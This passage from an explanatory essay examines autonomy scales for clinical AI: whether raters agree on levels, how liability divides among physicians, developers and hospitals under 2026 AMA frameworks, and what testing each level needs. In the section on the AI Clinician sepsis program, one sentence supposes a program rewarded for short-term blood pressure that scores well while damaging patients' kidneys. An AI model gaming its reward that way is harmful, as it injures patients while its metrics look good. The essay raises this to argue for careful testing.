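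The word "autonomous" causes a similar problem. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* describes the pilot as an evaluation of "autonomous AI". The pilot began with a physician approving every prescription, so the term fits the plan better than it fits Phase One.

### Whether different people would choose the same level

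A scale is useful for comparing products only if people given the same facts usually choose the same level. But experts have described the eye-screening program IDx-DR in ways that imply different levels.

Kim and colleagues published a chart that places existing AI systems on their scale, but they chose the placements themselves and did not test whether others would agree. Three physicians rated how proactive the benchmark's tasks were, from 0 to 1, and their intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency between raters, was 0.61. Kim and colleagues call this good, though it would count as moderate under some guidelines. Because the physicians rated test tasks rather than AI systems, the result is not evidence that people would agree on a system's autonomy level.

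The dental scale has had no empirical validation or formal consensus process, and its author warns that some examples could span neighbouring levels. Liu and Liu applied their gradient to both documented systems and invented scenarios, but state that this does not establish its reliability.

A basic study would be cheap. Researchers could write descriptions of 50 systems and ask clinicians, developers and regulators to classify them independently. Simple percentages would flatter the scale, because raters who put nearly everything at Level 1 would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

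κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agreed on 35 of the 50 systems, their observed agreement would be 70%. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, kappa would be (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Weighted kappa can treat some disagreements as worse than others. The usual method penalises larger gaps between levels more heavily, but on an autonomy scale it also matters where the gap falls. Confusing A0 with A1 would rarely endanger anyone, while confusing A2 with A3 could lead a hospital to assume that a doctor will check prescriptions when none will.

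The descriptions would also have to specify the workflow. If raters knew only that a program "manages blood pressure with AI", one might imagine it advising a doctor and another changing doses on its own. They could then choose A1 and A3 even though they agreed on what those levels mean.

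## Responsibility and evidence at each level

People who agree on a system's level can still disagree about who is responsible for its mistakes and how much testing it needs before a hospital uses it at that level. The scales that address responsibility mostly assign it to whoever makes the decision. This works well when one party clearly decides, but less well at the middle levels, where it is less clear who decides.

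### Liability when the decision moves

In the 2020 proposal, Bitterman and colleagues hold the clinician liable for errors made with an assistive program, because the clinician makes the final judgement. For autonomous programs, they cite the AMA's recommendation that developers should be liable for their software's medical errors. At Level 3, where a clinician is only the backup, they would ask whether the AI caused the error directly or the clinician caused it after taking over.

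The Level 3 rule is easy to apply in some cases. Suppose a program prescribes for simple bladder infections and refers all other patients to a doctor. If it prescribes a drug despite a listed allergy to it, the developer is liable. If it correctly refers a patient with fever and the doctor misjudges how ill she is, the doctor is liable.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the program hands over a patient with a summary that omits her allergy, and the doctor prescribes the drug. The doctor made the decision but was misled by the program's summary. The program might also request help at three in the morning and get no answer because the hospital has one doctor covering four wards. The hospital seems most at fault in that case, but the rule covers only the AI and the clinician. Applying the rule at all would require a record of when the program requested help, what it displayed and when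 the doctor opened the case.

Festor and colleagues have no such special case, and place the "burden of responsibility" on the AI from Level 3 upwards. They don't say who would pay a harmed patient. A program can't pay damages or lose a licence, so "AI" here has to mean a person or company.

### Whether software can be responsible

Verdicchio and Perin argue that responsibility can't pass to an AI system at all. They accept that causes outside people's control shape human choices too, so a program isn't excused just because its behaviour has causes. In their view, a responsible agent must be able to deliberate and respond to rules, and must be aware of its decisions as its own. Blame and punishment depend on this awareness because they are meant to influence people who can recognise an act as theirs. An AI system might be highly autonomous, but it lacks this awareness, so punishing it would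 not influence it in that way.

They would still allow action against a dangerous system, such as suspending, reprogramming or even destroying it, to prevent further harm. But the duties would stay with the people who made or used the system. They warn that blaming the AI could otherwise let those people escape responsibility.

The argument from awareness is weaker than it seems, at least for legal liability, because courts hold companies liable and companies aren't conscious either. But a company has assets, and managers who will change its behaviour to avoid paying damages again. A dosing program has neither, so Verdicchio and Perin's practical conclusion holds even if one doubts their account of moral agency.

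They also object that autonomy is hard to define when people write the system's instructions. They quote a European ethics advisory group's view that no artefact can be called autonomous in the "original ethical sense". The objection is strongest for older software. If a programmer wrote the rule "no fever and no back pain, so prescribe nitrofurantoin", the program carries out the programmer's decision.

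Machine learning weakens the objection somewhat. Verdicchio and Perin explain that people still set the goals and supply the data, but the rules form inside mathematical functions too complex for programmers to follow. So although people write the instructions for learning, nobody writes the rule that sets a particular patient's dose.

Levels can mostly be assigned without deciding whether a program governs itself. A hospital can see whether a doctor releases each prescription, and a program made entirely of hand-written rules could be at a high level if nobody supervised it. The objection that these programs don't govern themselves is still a good reason to prefer "automation" to "autonomy", as SAE does. It also shows why the word "autonomous" doesn't imply that no human is responsible.

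### Physicians, developers and hospitals

If responsibility has to stay with people, someone has to divide it among them. The AMA published two frameworks on this in October 2026. The first covers AI agents and came out when there was no federal regulation, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*. Its main principle is that an AI system has to earn its authority, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*.

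The second framework followed on 29 October. It builds on the first and sets out who should bear responsibility for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). It gives physicians, developers and health-care organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA presents it as a call for "clear accountability to protect patients" and to support responsible innovation. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, explains the reasoning that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when they don't control much of the AI's development and deployment.

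Including the organisation improves on the 2020 rule. In the example of the doctor covering four wards, the developer could be responsible for whether the program recognised its limits, the doctor for what she did once she saw the case, and the hospital for having too few staff to answer the call.

Contracts can undo such a division of responsibility. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses make one party cover another's losses, so a hospital that signs one could have to pay for a defect in software it didn't write.

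In November, the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA wants manufacturers and vendors to bear responsibility in such cases. Hospitals, insurers and others would be responsible if they required the use of a product that then caused harm. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

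This conflicts with the 2020 proposal's rule for assistive software. Under the AMA's policy, a physician who followed an assistive program's recommendation might not be liable if she used the program as intended. In one of the AMA's examples, the program makes a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to check those inputs.

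The AMA represents physicians, so its support for limiting their liability is unsurprising. Its example is still convincing, because it makes little sense to blame a physician for missing an error she had no way to find. The policy is harder to defend when she could have found the error in ten seconds and didn't look, because full protection would remove one of her reasons to look. In Liu and Wu's small trial, physicians who shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers judged their own accuracy worse than the control group did, which is weak evidence that the wording of a liability rule can affect care.

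A better test might be whether the physician had the information and time to catch the error. In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy to promote decision-support tools that physicians can "understand, evaluate, and trust", which would help with the information. The test would make liability depend on working conditions as well as the level of autonomy, much like the definition of meaningful review in Utah's draft law.

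### Liability in contracts and courts

Existing law doesn't follow the ladders closely. Bettelheim and Owens report that in an Alabama wrongful-death case involving a tool that screened for heart abnormalities, the software developer was not liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. This outcome resembles the 2020 rule for assistive software, but it was based on the developer's own contract.

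If liability depends on a product's official level, developers have a reason to keep that level low. A company could sell a program that prepares 60 prescriptions for a doctor to release in three minutes, state in the licence that the doctor makes every decision, and leave her with most of the risk. Moving the same program to A3 would save the doctor those three minutes, but the company could then owe large damages.

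Courts may be growing less receptive to this defence. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that US courts are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. But Medical Economics (2025) still quoted the view that physicians "bear the biggest risk", and that hospitals are also at risk if they fail to vet and govern their tools.

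A product's route to market could also affect liability. In *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), a Louisiana court considered whether a manufacturer could use the FDA's De Novo authorisation, a route for new kinds of device, to block broad injury and product-liability claims. The case did not directly involve AI, but many AI devices use the same route. If courts widely accepted that defence, patients harmed by an autonomous program might struggle to recover damages from its developer, which the AMA wants to hold liable.

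Some developers accept liability voluntarily. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye-screening program formerly called IDx-DR, says it has done so for years. Accepting liability is more informative than calling a product "autonomous" in marketing, because the developer may have to pay for the program's mistakes. It is easier to accept liability for a program that looks for one disease than for an agent that might manage any patient in a hospital.

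Licensing also limits how much responsibility can move. A bill in the House of Representatives, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, concerns whether AI approved by the FDA could prescribe drugs. A 2026 resolution submitted to the AMA opposes independent licences for AI, citing the bill and the Utah pilot. By November, the AMA had made its position clear in the title of *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

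A medical licence lets a board investigate a doctor and stop her from practising. A regulator can also stop a program by withdrawing its authorisation, which would affect every hospital that uses it at once. AI can therefore be controlled without a medical licence, but a program at A3 then needs some other legal basis for prescribing, such as the temporary waiver in Utah.

### Testing before a system acts alone

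Bitterman and colleagues recommend following tests on outside data with a supervised pilot, staffed by clinicians ready to step in and data scientists who understand the model's limits. The pilot also lets developers train users and improve the interface. They also recommend that software meant to work autonomously pass safety tests as an assistive tool before anyone evaluates it as an autonomous one.

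This order protects patients during testing but, as in Utah's first phase, the doctor's corrections can hide the program's mistakes. If a doctor corrects 20 dangerous prescriptions out of 1,000, no patient is harmed, but the program still made a dangerous mistake in 2% of cases. The test therefore has to record the program's output before the doctor changes it. It should also record whether staff helped in less obvious ways, such as by retaking a blurred photograph.

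The number of cases matters too. If a program makes no serious error in *n* independent cases, the highest error rate compatible with this, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3/*n*. For 250 cases, about the size of the first phase in Utah, that is 1.2%. To show a rate below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error. Few pilots are that large, which is one reason Bitterman and colleagues also want quality control and monitoring to continue after a product is on the market, particularly for autonomous systems.

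They ask for measures of safety, effectiveness and fairness, including "diagnosability", or whether a system can give a patient a result at all. An eye-screening program might be right on 95% of the photographs it can read but unable to read those of many older patients with cataracts. Its accuracy would look excellent, but the figure would leave those patients out.

Different levels also need different metrics, which Ye and colleagues match to what a model is allowed to do. Accurate answers to general questions may be enough at L0, but an L1 program that extracts medications from a record also has to find all of them. L2 tests have to check whether the advice would harm the particular patient, and L3 tests have to check whether the agent used its tools correctly and stopped where it should. A high score on a medical examination is therefore poor evidence for an L3 agent, because the examination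 doesn't test actions such as ordering scans.

The same approach works for Festor and colleagues' levels. The evidence in this table is inferred from their definitions:

| Level | What changes | New evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The AI recommends | The advice is accurate, and the team can work without it |
| 2 | The AI acts while a clinician watches | The clinician notices wrong actions in time to correct them |
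| 3 | The clinician is only on call | The AI recognises doubtful cases, and someone responds quickly enough |
| 4 | No clinician is available | The AI handles every situation within its scope safely |

The evidence for Level 3 covers both the program and the hospital. A developer can show that its program signals for help at the right time, but it needs the hospital to show that someone responds.

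Festor and colleagues consider the requirements at Level 1 "quite low", because a fault in the AI should have little effect on whether the team makes appropriate decisions. This is too optimistic if doctors tend to follow the advice, as they often did in the trials with planted errors.

### Why a sepsis program is harder to test

The way a program learned its task also affects how researchers can test it. Most diagnostic AI uses supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. To test a program that detects strokes, researchers can give it brain scans that experts have labelled and count its mistakes.

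Festor and colleagues' sepsis program, the AI Clinician, was trained with reinforcement learning to improve on doctors' decisions rather than copy them. Festor and colleagues give three reasons why safety evidence is harder to collect for such a system.

Without an agreed gold standard for treatment, researchers have no right answers to test a clinical AI against. Doctors treating sepsis, for example, have several goals, which can conflict. Giving a lot of fluid may raise the heart's output for a while but impair the blood supply to the organs and increase the risk of kidney failure later.

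The program can't safely learn by trial and error on patients, and no simulator reproduces the human body accurately enough to be used instead. It has to learn largely from records of what doctors did. If it selects a strategy that doctors rarely tried, the records contain little evidence about whether that strategy works.

The effects of a dose appear at different times and are hard to separate from other influences. Blood pressure may respond immediately, the kidneys after hours or days, and the patient's final outcome may not be known for weeks. Sicker patients also tend to get more treatment, which can make a helpful drug look harmful. Developers have to choose which result the program is rewarded for. A program rewarded only for good blood pressure an hour after a dose could score well while damaging patients' kidneys.

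These problems make Bitterman and colleagues' assistive stage less informative. An expert can usually establish who was right when a doctor rejects a stroke program's reading. But if a doctor rejects the AI Clinician's dose, the program may have made a mistake or found a better treatment, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which. A randomised trial comparing patients' outcomes would be much better evidence. Until one is done, there is a strong case for keeping such a program at Level 1, however good its results on old records.

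Festor and colleagues are working on a safety case for the AI Clinician. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. Theirs would vary with the intended level of autonomy and with how ready the clinical environment is. Liu and Liu also propose an autonomy safety case in their paper on the A0–A4 gradient.

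The safety case for a blood-pressure program at A2 might be that it rarely suggests a dangerous dose and that a doctor checks every dose before the patient gets it. Moving to A3 removes the doctor's check, so repeating the old accuracy figures would not be enough. The hospital would also need another safeguard, such as a limit on how far the program can change a dose, and evidence that the safeguard works.

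### The categories regulators use

Regulators already make some of the distinctions in the ladders, but the main schemes described here use their own categories. Utah's draft law has three classes, based on whether and when a provider reviews the output. The AMA's three levels of autonomous software affect how American doctors report and bill for services, but the AMA is a professional association and can't approve products.

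The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk. Verdicchio and Perin list the categories in the 2021 proposal for the Act as unacceptable, high, and low or minimal risk, with medical devices as an example of high risk. A program that recommends a dose and one that gives it could both be high-risk, although they would be at different levels on most autonomy scales. Verdicchio and Perin also cite Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation as restricting decisions based "solely on automated processing". This restriction is closer to a limit on autonomy, but it has exceptions, including for explicit consent.

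In the United States, the FDA did not need a numbered scale to authorise IDx-DR as an autonomous system. Bettelheim and Owens report that the agency is now considering whether AI-enabled medical devices need a new framework. A scale could be part of that framework, but the FDA would still regulate only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. A hospital may also use AI outside that definition, and would have to decide for itself what evidence to require before giving it more autonomy.
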